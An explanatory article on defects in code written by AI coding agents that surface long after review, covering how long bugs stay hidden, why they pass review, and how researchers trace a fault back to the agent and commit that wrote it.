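# Defects in code written by AI agents that surface long after review

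## What counts as a late defect, and how long defects usually stay hidden

An AI coding agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out software tasks described in ordinary language. It reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and returns a finished change. Examples include GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. Open-source projects and companies now accept many of the changes these agents write. Some of these changes contain defects, which are faults that make the code behave wrongly, insecurely or inefficiently. Tests and human reviewers catch many defects before anyone uses the code, but others go unnoticed for weeks, months or years.

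Human programmers have always left hidden defects in their code, and researchers have spent more than a decade measuring how long they last. We need those measurements to tell whether a defect found eight months late in an agent's code is unusual.

### One change and its four dates

Suppose a company asks an agent to let customers download their invoices. The agent writes sixty lines, the tests pass, and it opens a pull request, a proposal to add recorded changes (commits) to the project. A developer reviews it and asks for a clearer error message, then merges it (accepts it into the shared code) on 3 March. Customers start downloading invoices the same week. The new code checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them, so any logged-in visitor can read a stranger's invoice by changing the number in the web address. The first person to try this is a customer,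 on 20 November, who reports it to the company. A developer merges a one-line fix on 24 November, and the company publishes a security notice on 10 December.

The defect was introduced on 3 March, discovered on 20 November, fixed on 24 November and publicly disclosed on 10 December. Between introduction and discovery it was a latent defect, meaning that it was in the merged code but nobody had noticed it. The detection lag is the length of that period, here 262 days. A related term in the testing literature is "residual" defect, which *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) uses for any fault that gets through testing and shows up in operation, however long that takes.

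Real cases do not always follow this order. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, describe a similar timeline for security flaws that adds the date when every affected machine has the patch, and they note that any stage can take no time. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports that the median fix for JavaScript packages came about 19 days before the flaw was published. For Apache's Java libraries, *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) reports that the first safe release came a median of 117 days after disclosure. Bugs that do not affect security usually have no disclosure date.

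Most studies record only the introduction and the fix, because both are commits, which version control timestamps. Discovery leaves a record only if the finder files a report. Disclosure dates exist for catalogued vulnerabilities, known as CVEs, but Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, warn against relying on them, since maintainers may assign a CVE retroactively and publish it well after the fix. Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, wanted to measure the time from disclosure to fix across package registries but measured a different interval instead, because many records lacked a disclosure date and others had one later than the patch.

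So the date of the fix usually stands in for the date of discovery. This adds four days in the invoice example, but it can add much more. *SoK* (2026) reports that, in a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes security findings to vendors, the median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. An error of that size is tolerable when the lag is several years, but would not be if the lag were three months.

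The introduction date is the less reliable of the two. Researchers usually infer it with SZZ, an algorithm that traces a bug fix back through the code's history and often finds several candidate commits. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) reports a mean lifetime of 883 or 1,350 days for 549 Android flaws, depending on which candidate is treated as the introduction.

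### Dormant bugs

An older name for much of this is "dormant bugs". In *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs*, Chen, Nagappan and colleagues (2014) called a bug dormant if it was introduced in one version and not reported until after the next version's release. In the bug trackers of 20 Apache projects, they found 5,113 dormant bugs and 12,074 that had been reported sooner. A median of 33% of the bugs introduced in a version were reported only in later versions, and 18.9% of the bugs reported against a typical version came from earlier ones. Of the files that looked clean at release, a median of 29.4% contained a bug that was reported later.

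Chen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the definition, which is that it counts versions rather than days. One of the projects, Wicket, sometimes released a new version within a week or two, so a bug there could qualify as dormant soon after it was introduced. The introduction dates also depend on what developers entered in the "affected version" field, which was blank for about a quarter of the fixed bugs.

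Developers fixed dormant bugs in a median of 5 days, against 8 for other bugs, although the fixes were larger (19 lines against 10). The developers who fixed dormant bugs also had far more experience in the project. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that projects treat such bugs as important once they find them, even if nobody noticed them for years.

Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, studied how dormant defects affect attempts to learn from bug data. Code whose only defects are dormant gets labelled "not defective", and they call such code "snoring". One file in the BookKeeper project looks clean in releases seven and eight when judged at release eight, but defective in both when judged after release eleven, because somebody found the bug in the meantime. When Falessi and colleagues trained 15 kinds of defect-predicting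 software on labels containing this error, every one missed more defects. Dropping the apparently clean code of the latest release from the training data raised recall, the share of real defects that the software catches, by about 30%.

The newest code therefore looks cleaner than it is, simply because it is new, and nearly all agent-written code is new.

### Survival curves, censoring and hazard ratios

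A study has to end at some point, but the code it tracks remains in use. Survival analysis, a set of methods familiar from medical trials, can account for this. An example with ten invented lines of code shows how.

An agent wrote five of the lines and a person wrote the other five. The study tracks the first change anyone makes to each line. Three of the agent's lines change after 2, 4 and 8 months, and two of the person's change after 3 and 10. Two more lines, one from each author, joined the project late and have only six months of history, with no change so far. The last three, one from the agent and two from the person, are still unchanged when the study ends at twelve months.

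Five of the ten lines thus have no known waiting time, only a minimum: "at least six months" or "at least twelve". This is right-censoring. The Kaplan–Meier method uses those lines for as long as they are under observation and then lets them drop out. At each change it multiplies the running share of unchanged lines by the fraction that came through:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} \times \frac{n_k - d_k}{n_k}, \qquad S_0 = 1$$

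Here $S_k$ is the share of lines still unchanged after the $k$-th date on which any line changes, $n_k$ is the number of lines under observation just before that date, and $d_k$ is the number that change on that date.

| Month | Lines under observation | Lines changed | Share still unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 42% |

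The last column, plotted against time, is a survival curve. Leaving out the two lines with short histories underestimates the share unchanged after a year, at 37.5%, while assuming they stayed unchanged all year overestimates it, at 50%.

The hazard ratio compares the rates at which the agent's lines and the person's lines change. Each rate is the number of changes divided by line-months, the total months for which lines were under observation and unchanged. The agent's lines had 3 changes in 32 line-months, or 0.094 a month, and the person's had 2 in 43, or 0.047 a month, so the ratio is about 2. Cox regression, the usual tool, assumes a steady ratio but not steady rates, and gives about 2.1 for these ten lines. An agent line that has lasted until today is therefore about twice as likely to change tomorrow as a human line of the same age. A ratio below 1 would mean that agent lines last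 longer. With so few lines, the ratio is worthless as evidence. If somebody had changed one more human line in month twelve, the simple ratio would have dropped to 1.3.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applies the same two methods to 854,139 real lines. People also rewrite code to add features, so a changed line is not necessarily faulty. The arithmetic also works for defects if the event is a fix, but with a serious limitation. A researcher can list every merged line at the outset, but only those defects that somebody has already found, a problem statisticians call right truncation.

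### The lags in human-written code

Three figures for how long defects stay hidden in human-written code come up often. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) covers the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Securing the world's software* (GitHub, 2021) covers open-source packages, using data up to September 2020. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) covers the libraries that encrypt internet traffic. The table also includes two broader vulnerability studies.

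| Study | Defects covered | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu | 125,183 kernel bugs of all kinds | Commit that the fix names as the cause | Fixing commit | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |
| GitHub | Vulnerabilities in six package ecosystems | Versions listed as affected | Disclosure | Typically 218 weeks |
| Blessing and colleagues | 201 vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries | Release of first affected version | Release of patch | Median 4.18 years |
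| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 C and C++ projects | Estimated date of introducing commit | Last fixing commit | Mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Akhavani and colleagues | Vulnerabilities in eight package registries | Release of first vulnerable version | Release of first fixed version | Means from 2.3 years (Rust) to 4.0 (Ruby) |

GitHub's figure of 218 weeks is 1,526 days, one day less than the median Blessing and colleagues found, but the match is a coincidence. Security notices often describe a flaw as affecting "version X and before". GitHub accepted such statements as written, and says in a footnote that its method "likely skews long". Blessing and colleagues concluded that the phrase is almost always wrong and avoided software whose flaws are usually reported that way. Unlike GitHub, they measured how long an attacker could exploit a flaw, and they regard their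 result as a lower bound because users install patches late. Their results also vary widely between projects, from 1.65 years for GnuTLS to 12.43 for Mozilla's NSS.

How long defects stay hidden depends on the type of defect at least as much as on how the time is measured. Alexopoulos and colleagues give a mean of 4.7 years for vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, more than twice Qu's figure for bugs in the same software. Qu counted every bug whose fix carries a `Fixes:` tag, a line in which kernel developers name the commit at fault, and only 158 of those records have a CVE number. Many of the rest are everyday faults that people notice soon, and 57% of Qu's bugs lasted less than a year. The mean is far above the median because 13.5% of the bugs lasted over five years, including one that lasted 20.7. The tags also appear on only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix, so the sample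 leans towards bugs whose cause somebody traced.

Even within one data set, the choice of years changes how long bugs appear to stay hidden. When Qu looked only at fixes made in 2025, the mean lifetime rose to 2.8 years and the median to 1.0, because that year's fixes included a backlog of very old bugs. None of the bugs introduced in 2010 were found within a year, compared with 69% of those introduced in 2022. Qu warns that the average lifetimes of recent bugs will grow as more of them are found, but treats the rise in the one-year share as real progress. Some of it probably is, but a share of exactly zero for 2010 is hard to believe. More likely, developers had not yet adopted the tag, so the data set misses quick fixes from that time.

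Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential distribution fits vulnerability lifetimes well, except for the longest-lived 6%. This means the hazard is constant, so a flaw that has stayed hidden for five years is as likely to come to light next month as one introduced last week. With a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, the distribution also implies that only about 22% of the vulnerabilities that are eventually fixed are fixed within a year of being introduced. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, half of the flaws stayed unfixed for more than a year.

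Newer studies do not show the lag shrinking. Akhavani and colleagues found that the average lifespan of a flaw across package registries rose from 1,056 to 1,956 days between 2017 and 2024. Part of that rise is arithmetic, since a flaw cannot be older than the package it is in. Alexopoulos and colleagues also saw lifetimes rise, and link the increase to the ageing of the code as a whole. In the most recent kernel study, Przymus and colleagues examined 6,464 CVEs, treating unfixed ones as censored. They found that newer kernel versions get their fixes sooner and that a flaw's severity score makes almost no difference. Their lifetimes are not directly comparable with older figures, because the kernel project has assigned its own CVEs since February 2024 and gives one to almost any fix for "a weakness or an unexpected result". A kernel CVE is therefore now closer to a bug in Qu's sense.

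Late discovery, then, is normal in software. A serious flaw that surfaces in agent-written code after eight months would have surfaced early by the standards of human-written code. We need to explain any difference that agents make to the number of defects, their kind, how long they stay hidden, or who is around to notice them.

*Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026), a follow-up on the kernel data, split the bugs by who had fixed them. Bugs fixed by their own author, about 30% of the total, had lasted 0.88 years on average, compared with 2.59 years for those fixed by someone else. Qu attributes the difference to ownership, since authors know what their code assumes and keep an eye on it. The comparison can't settle that, because authors are most likely to fix bugs that turn up while they are still working on the same code, and the slower bugs may surface after they have moved on. If Qu is right,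 though, bugs in an agent's change are likely to stay hidden longer, unless the developer who merged it knows the code well enough to take the author's place.

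## Why some defects pass review and stay hidden

A defect has no effect until some condition sets it off. That condition is its trigger, and in the invoice example it is a customer who changes the number in the web address. Suppose that 1,000 customers a day open an invoice and that one in 50,000 tries another number. The trigger then occurs about once in 50 days. If only one in five of the people who see a stranger's invoice report it, the company should expect to wait about 250 days before it hears of the flaw. For any trigger that occurs at a steady rate $\lambda$, with a probability $q$ that somebody recognises the effect as a fault and reports it:

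$$\text{expected detection lag} = \frac{1}{\lambda q}$$

Tests and reviewers remove many of the defects that are triggered often and have visible effects, so those that get through tend to be triggered rarely (a small $\lambda$), have effects that are hard to see (a small $q$), or both.

The value of $q$ can be smaller than people expect. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 defects from 35 popular open-source projects. Each had passed review, and a later pull request repaired it after a median of 88 days. In 129 cases the code returned a wrong result without an error message. If the result was a plausible number, a user could see it every day and might never think to report it.

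### What sets a defect off

Most triggers belong to one of four groups: a code path that rarely runs, an attacker, heavy load, or a later change to the surrounding code. A fifth group of faults has no trigger, because the code works but uses more resources than it should. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, documented cases from all five groups. They ran static analysis (using software to check code for known fault patterns without running it) on the files before and after each of some 300,000 commits that carry the name of an AI coding tool.

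In firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting text from websites, Devin added a call that passes a value named `cache`, which the surrounding method never defines. Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the program started normally and failed only if somebody called that method. The maintainer removed the argument 42 days later in a commit whose title concerns a different error, so they may have found it by accident. A reviewer could have caught the fault by comparing the call with the method's short list of parameters, some 4,000 lines into the file. A test that called the method once would also have exposed it.

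In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced a fixed waiting time with a named constant without defining it. The broken file was a test script that checks the camera's frame rate. The title of the later fix links the script to a weekly automated run, but a maintainer didn't add the missing line for more than three weeks. A reviewer would have had to search the file for the definition, and few people do that when a change replaces a bare number with a sensible name, because it looks like an improvement. Running the script once would have exposed the error, though that presumably requires a camera. Static analysis flags this kind of error in seconds, so it seems that the project didn't require a clean result before merging.

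A defect that appears only in an unusual environment can stay hidden, much like one in a rarely run path. Patel and colleagues describe a change to Pytest, a testing tool for Python, that made it recognise isolated installations by a standard marker file. Conda, a widely used package manager, does not create that file. Users reported the breakage 23 days after the merge. To prevent it, the reviewer would have had to know this about conda, or someone would have had to run the tests on a machine that used it.

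Ordinary use may never trigger a security flaw. In data-formulator, a Microsoft tool for exploring data, Copilot added a refresh feature that builds a database query by pasting in a table name supplied by the user. The query works with normal names, so normal tests pass. But if the name contains database commands, the database may run them, which could let an attacker read or change data. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to ask who controls the name, or a test would have had to submit a malicious one. Prepared statements, the usual remedy, protect values but not table names, so the code would also have had to check the name against the existing tables. The query stayed for several weeks, until the maintainer removed it while reworking the code.

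Load and slow networks are hard to reproduce before a merge. In December 2024 Devin added a web request without a time limit to a search tool from crewAI, which makes software for building agents. If the remote server never answers, the program may wait forever. Test servers answer promptly, so catching the defect would have required one set up not to respond. The request was still in the latest version when Liu and colleagues checked in 2026.

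Copilot wrote a line in hysteria2, a network tool, that was harmless at the time. It sent the operating system a command to stop a service, using a setting, `shell=True`, that makes the system interpret special characters in the command. This setting lets anyone who controls part of the text add other commands, but here the text was fixed. The line would become dangerous only if a later developer or agent inserted user input. Tests of the current behaviour would not expose that risk, and a reviewer would have had to object to working code because of a change nobody had proposed. A later Copilot-assisted commit, with a title about improving security, removed the setting. If someone had inserted user input before then, it would be debatable whether the original commit or the commit that added the input introduced the flaw.

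Claude left an unused variable in Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files. No user could have reported it, but the maintainer removed it the next day because the project's own checker flagged it. Without such a checker, this kind of fault surfaces only if somebody happens to read the code or, where it wastes computing time, looks into the computing bill.

### Who looks at the change before the merge

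Catching these faults took a specific effort from a reviewer, and much agent-written code has no record of anyone making that effort. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review by a person or a bot, and another 22.7% had been reviewed only by bots. That leaves about 16% with any recorded human involvement in review.

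Those figures are weaker evidence about agents than they seem. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, 69.9% of agent pull requests and 69.2% of human ones had no recorded human involvement. The high overall figure comes from the remaining projects, where about 74% of agent pull requests had no recorded review. Their method also misses maintainers who read a change and approve it without commenting. But about a quarter of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human ones.

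*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gives a similar comparison for merged code. On average, a project merged 34.5% of its agent pull requests and 30.5% of its human ones with no human review. The two groups differed more in who did the reviewing. Only about a quarter of agent pull requests involved anyone besides the person who had invoked the agent. That person counts as an independent reviewer if the agent is regarded as the author, but not if it is regarded as a tool. For latent defects, it seems more accurate to regard the agent as a tool, because whoever wrote the request will probably check that the code does what they asked, and the triggers above are mostly things that nobody thought to ask about.

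*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks how code review thinned out month by month at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI tools on output, the researchers compared each developer's monthly count before and after they began using the tools, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. For review, they could follow only company-wide trends, which may also have other causes.

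The company reached its target only in the tenth month. By then the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person commented during review fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without commenting.

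About half of all pull requests at this company got a silent approval throughout the study period, which suggests that Duma and colleagues' count could miss much human review. The record doesn't show how carefully the approver read the code. According to He and colleagues, pull requests labelled as AI-written were also no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. The volume of code had reduced review for everyone.

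Defects did not visibly increase. The share of changes that the company reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out problems that take longer to appear. That reading is right, since a two-week window would have missed the errors in both firecrawl and librealsense.

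Automated reviewers now cover much of what people skip, and they do well when the fault is visible in the changed lines. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote an error handler that silently discarded any failure to load a file, which could have hidden other faults for a long time. An AI reviewer's comments led to a fix within hours. *CR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on real bugs, reports that they find severe defects more often than minor ones but struggle with those that depend on code or settings outside the change. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that agents find in a project with the ones its maintainers eventually fix. Of the bugs maintainers fix, 10.8% appear only in a specific environment, like the Pytest fault, compared with 0.7% of the bugs agents find. Most of the bugs agents find need only a particular input to appear.

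Patel and colleagues tested whether agents foresee such defects in their own code. They gave eleven models the original tasks behind the 212 defects, without mentioning the defects. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% when the code also had to avoid the later defect. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 24.5%. When the researchers described the defect to the models, the average rose to 91.2%, so the difficulty lies almost entirely in recognising the problem rather than in writing the code. Prompting the models to think ahead helped some of them, but those models often did worse on the original task. Popular add-on instructions for code review did not help.

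### Flaws that no single line contains

In *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, Theori, a company that sells security testing, looked at which flaws agents leave in code that nobody reviews. It had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 27 small applications. Some were link shorteners built from a careful specification, and others were message boards built from a casual request. Theori also included one large application, a widely used message-board system that an AI had rewritten to make it more secure. It scanned all 28 with its own product and kept 434 findings, 196 from the small applications and 238 from the large one.

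Injection flaws, such as the one in the data-formulator query, accounted for only 3 of the 196 findings in the small applications, though the company had expected many. Resource exhaustion was the most common class, at 21% of all findings. It covers code that lets a visitor request unlimited records or send unlimited requests until the server slows down or fails. Access-control gaps, which let a user reach other people's data as in the invoice example, made up 11% of the findings in the small applications and 28% in the large one.

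In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says that an injection flaw is visible in one line of code and takes one line to fix. A sensible request limit, by contrast, depends on how much traffic the service should expect, and that number is often not in the code. An ownership check is simple in a small application, but a large application needs it in hundreds of places, and missing one leaves a vulnerability.

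The explanation is plausible, but the detailed results fit it less neatly than the headline figures do. Injection was not rare in the large application, making up 41 of its 238 findings (17%). The 21% figure for resource exhaustion combines an average of 36% in the small applications with 9% in the large one. That drop raises the combined share of all other defects, but even with resource exhaustion excluded, access control rises from 18% in the small applications to 31% in the large one. There was also only one large application, and it differed from the others in more than size because the AI was reworking old code.

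Theori also has a commercial interest in the results, because its own scanner found and scored the flaws. The company describes all 434 as proven exploitable in one place and as "not exploit-proven" in another. It tested no human-written applications for comparison. The small applications had no real users, so the test shows which flaws exist but not how long they would have stayed hidden. Still, the most common classes of flaw need heavy load or a curious visitor to trigger them.

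Other security companies report a similar pattern. According to SecurityWeek, Tenzai had five coding agents build the same three applications and found 69 vulnerabilities, but few were of kinds for which good practice is well established. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that DryRun found many logic and authorization flaws that pattern-based scanners had missed. Such scanners recognise dangerous function calls but do not work out whether a login check applies to every route into the program, which a tool sold by DryRun is meant to do.

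Experienced human reviewers also miss such flaws. Przymus and colleagues inspected 23 large commits that had introduced vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel. Most were new drivers or extensive rewrites that were competently engineered and reviewed but had faults in edge cases, such as the timing of simultaneous operations.

### Do the most serious defects surface last?

The worst defects may take longest to appear. Testers look hardest for defects that could cause serious failures, so any that get past them must have an unusual trigger. Some of the most important code, such as the routine that restores a backup, runs only when something else has gone wrong. Security flaws do harm only when an attacker exploits them, and the attacker has good reason to keep quiet about them.

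Serious defects do not, as a general rule, stay hidden longer than trivial ones. If an update locks every customer out of their account, the company will hear about it within minutes, whereas the trivial unused variable in Stirling-PDF could have stayed in the code for ever. Harm is not a term in the formula for the expected lag. It affects the lag only through $\lambda$ and $q$, and it can push them in either direction. People notice an outage sooner than a misaligned button, and security researchers prefer to hunt for severe flaws, but a flaw that takes five coincidences to set off will stay hidden however much damage it could do. The argument does imply that a serious defect still in the code after months of heavy use probably has a rare trigger or an effect that nobody recognises.

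Studies differ on whether more severe vulnerabilities last longer. In the Linux kernel, Przymus and colleagues found that severity makes almost no difference overall. The median time from introduction to fix was 2,115 days for critical flaws and 1,562 for low-severity ones, but those groups contain only 108 and 119 of the tens of thousands of records, too few to change the overall result. Przymus and colleagues also cite a study of Android in which more severe flaws lasted longer. *Chasing the Clock* (2025) reports the opposite for Java libraries, where critical vulnerabilities existed for 3,844 days on average and low-severity ones for 4,928. In *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), the source of the 218-week figure, GitHub also found that critical flaws come to light sooner, but could not say why.

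Some of the disagreement arises because studies start measuring a flaw's lifetime at different points. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measured from the first public mention of a flaw and found that projects fixed critical flaws fastest and low-severity ones slowest, though the relation was weak. Because the flaw is no longer hidden by then, this measures how urgently developers respond to it. Measuring from the flaw's introduction to its fix also includes the time it took to discover.

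A study's definition of severity can also limit how many late defects it counts as critical. Patel and colleagues had a language model grade their 212 late defects, and it rated only 5 as critical, 124 as major and 83 as minor. Their definition of "critical" requires a severe failure on a common path, and few defects on a common path stay hidden for 88 days, so the low count is weak evidence that late defects are rarely severe.

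## Tracing a defect back to the agent that wrote it

Fixing a late defect repairs one program, but learning anything more from it requires finding out which agent wrote the faulty code, which model it used and what instructions it was given. The search starts from the fix and goes back to the faulty lines, the commit that introduced them, the agent, and finally the model version and the session. The session is the recorded conversation in which a person gave the instructions and the agent carried them out.

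The undefined constant in librealsense is a good defect to trace because both Copilot's change (commit 5535b8a) and the maintainer's repair (commit 14026c8) are public.

### From the fix to the faulty commit

The version control system Git keeps every past state of a project. Its `git blame` command prints, beside each line of a file, the commit that last changed that line. In 2005 Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published a way of applying this to bug fixes, which is now called SZZ after their initials. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, describe the steps:

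1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, usually by matching commit messages to reports in the bug tracker.
2. Compare the files before and after the fix, and list the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. Run `git blame` on those lines as they stood just before the fix. Every commit it returns is a candidate.
4. Drop candidates that cannot be responsible, such as commits made after somebody had reported the bug. Keep them if they were failed attempts at a fix or caused a different bug.
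5. Treat the remaining candidates as the commits that introduced the bug.

Errors begin at the first step, identifying the commits that fix bugs. *SZZ Unleashed* (2019) explains that when the issue tracker is untidy, researchers count any commit with a word like "fix" in its message. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which about half of the supposed bug fixes were not bug fixes, often because developers had filed improvements as bugs.

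In librealsense the second step fails. The maintainer's fix adds a definition at line 37 and leaves the faulty line, 168, unchanged, so SZZ has no deleted line to trace for this fault. The title of the fix also mentions a second repair, to a "6fps bug". If that repair changed any lines, SZZ would trace them to commits unrelated to the missing constant. A person would do better, because Python's error message names the undefined constant, and running `git blame` on the line that uses it should lead to Copilot's commit.

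Fixes that only add lines are common. Lyu and colleagues tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 Linux kernel fixes for which developers had named the commit that introduced the bug in a `Fixes:` tag. About 17.5% of those fixes deleted no lines. In the invoice example, too, the fix only adds the missing ownership check. Missing ownership checks and missing request limits were the most common flaws in the agent-built applications that Theori scanned. If those results are typical, SZZ is weakest on the kind of flaw that agents tend to leave.

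In *AgenticSZZ*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often `git blame` finds the commit that introduced a defect. They took 2,102 fixes, mostly from the kernel, for which developers had already identified the 2,272 commits that introduced the defects. They then checked where those commits lay.

| Position of the guilty commit | Share |
|---|---|
| Among the commits that `git blame` returns | 57.2% |
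| Earlier than those commits | 10.3% |
| Between those commits and the fix | 17.7% |
| Untraceable, because the fix deleted no line | 14.1% |
| On a parallel branch | 0.7% |

The commit that `git blame` shows for a line may not be the one that introduced the defect. The defect came from an earlier commit if someone has since reformatted or reworked the line, and from a later one if the line was harmless until another commit changed something else, such as a setting. The commit that introduced a defect and the commit that fixed it can also change different files. In one kernel case, a developer changed the unit of a shared constant and forgot to update one of the files that needed a conversion. The fix went into that file, whose history doesn't contain the mistake. Over 13% of the defect-introducing commits in the kernel data share no file with their fix.

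If a person renames one variable in a line that an agent wrote, `git blame` attributes the whole line to the person. The tool cregit, which *An Empirical Study of Token-based Micro Commits* (2024) describes, avoids this by tracing each token (a word or symbol) separately. Rahman and colleagues cite a comparison in which tracing by token found the true origin in 94.5% to 99.2% of cases, against 75% to 91% for tracing by line. They also cite evidence that tidying edits, known as refactorings, account for 19.9% of the lines deleted in bug fixes, so many of the lines SZZ traces were never faulty.

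The result also depends on which algorithm Git uses to compare two versions of a file. The default, Myers, often matches unrelated blank lines and brackets. An alternative called Histogram looks for rare lines, such as the first line of a function, and aligns the rest around them. Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto (2019), in *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?*, ran SZZ with both on 10 Java projects and found that the two identified different commits as the source of the bug for 6.0% to 13.3% of the fixes. When they compared the two outputs by hand, Histogram described the code change better in 62.6% of files and Myers in 16.9%.

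These problems make SZZ inaccurate. In the kernel data, every version had a precision (the share of flagged commits that introduced a bug) and a recall (the share of bug-introducing commits that it flagged) between 0.40 and 0.60. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 0.66 but a precision of only 0.28 for the original algorithm on 79 Java bugs.

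Errors like these tend to hide differences between agents and people. Suppose that agents write 10% of a project's commits but cause 20% of its bugs. If half of the commits that SZZ flags are wrong, and agents wrote 10% of those wrong ones, agents will appear to cause 15% of the bugs. At a precision of 0.28, the figure would be about 13%, making a twofold difference look small.

Coding agents are better than SZZ at finding the commit that introduced a bug. Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code each project's history and the fix, but no method to follow. It reached a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.78, and each bug took about 50 seconds and cost about 17 cents. It hardly used `git blame`. In most runs it first listed past commits, often by title alone, and then opened the ones that looked relevant. Kondo and colleagues had removed the answers from the commit messages and blocked internet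 access, but the projects are public, so the model may have seen some of the original messages in training.

In 22 of the 79 cases, Claude Code disagreed at least once with the developers about which commit introduced the bug. Claude Code was wrong in 6 of these, the developers were wrong in 7, and the other 9 were ambiguous or incomplete. In 4 of those 9, one commit had introduced a latent fault and a later commit had triggered it, so the same test passed before the later commit and failed after it. Kondo and colleagues corrected wrong labels where they could, excluded the ambiguous cases, and calculated Claude Code's precision and recall at 0.94. That score is appropriate for bugs with a single clear origin, but when a defect surfaces late, there has been more time for a second commit to contribute to it.

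### From the commit to the agent

Programs that try to recognise AI-written code from its style do poorly on models and settings they were not built for, according to work cited in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Researchers instead look for signs of AI authorship in the project's records. For each commit, Liu and colleagues checked the account's login name, the author's name and email address, and any `Co-authored-by` line in the message. They attributed the librealsense commit to Copilot this way.

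Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for signs of coding agents and checked 495 of the matches by hand. Some matches were false, including some that were people named Claude. All the checked commits from agents' own bot accounts were genuine. Signatures in commit messages were genuine in 75% of the cases checked from an October 2025 snapshot and 90.5% from an April 2026 snapshot. For tags and patterns in author names, such as the "(aider)" that Aider adds, the figures were 79% and 87%.

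An agent's own bot account is the most reliable sign that it wrote a commit, but also one of the rarest. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October snapshot, and a search for its bot account alone would have found 3.3% of them. The full count is still a minimum, because an unknown number of commits carry no sign of an agent. The search found no trace of the editors Cursor and Windsurf in the commits, for example, although they had left configuration files in more than 32,000 projects by December 2024.

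Merging can also remove the signs that an agent wrote the code. Many projects "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one new commit and often drops the agent's name. OpenAI's Codex opened 814,522 pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its signature. Claude Code shows the reverse pattern, with more signed commits than its 5,137 pull requests in AIDev. Someone who traces a bug to a squashed commit can still identify the agent from the pull request, if the hosting site has kept it. A study based only on commits would count the same code as human-written.

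Even when a sign of an agent's involvement survives, it doesn't show that the agent wrote the faulty line. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. They read the commits in each one and judged who had made the substantive changes, ignoring edits such as changes to whitespace.

| Who made the substantive changes | Pull requests | Share |
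|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 218 | 67.1% |
| The agent and a person | 71 | 21.8% |
| Only a person | 20 | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 16 | 4.9% |

A second rater independently assessed 100 of the pull requests and mostly agreed with the first. The labels are more accurate for Devin, which works under its own account, than for assistants that a developer steers. Among the audited pull requests in the main analysis, the agent had made substantive changes in 98.4% of Devin's and 82.8% of the others. But if a developer copies an agent's code into their own commit, both the labels and the audit miss the agent's involvement.

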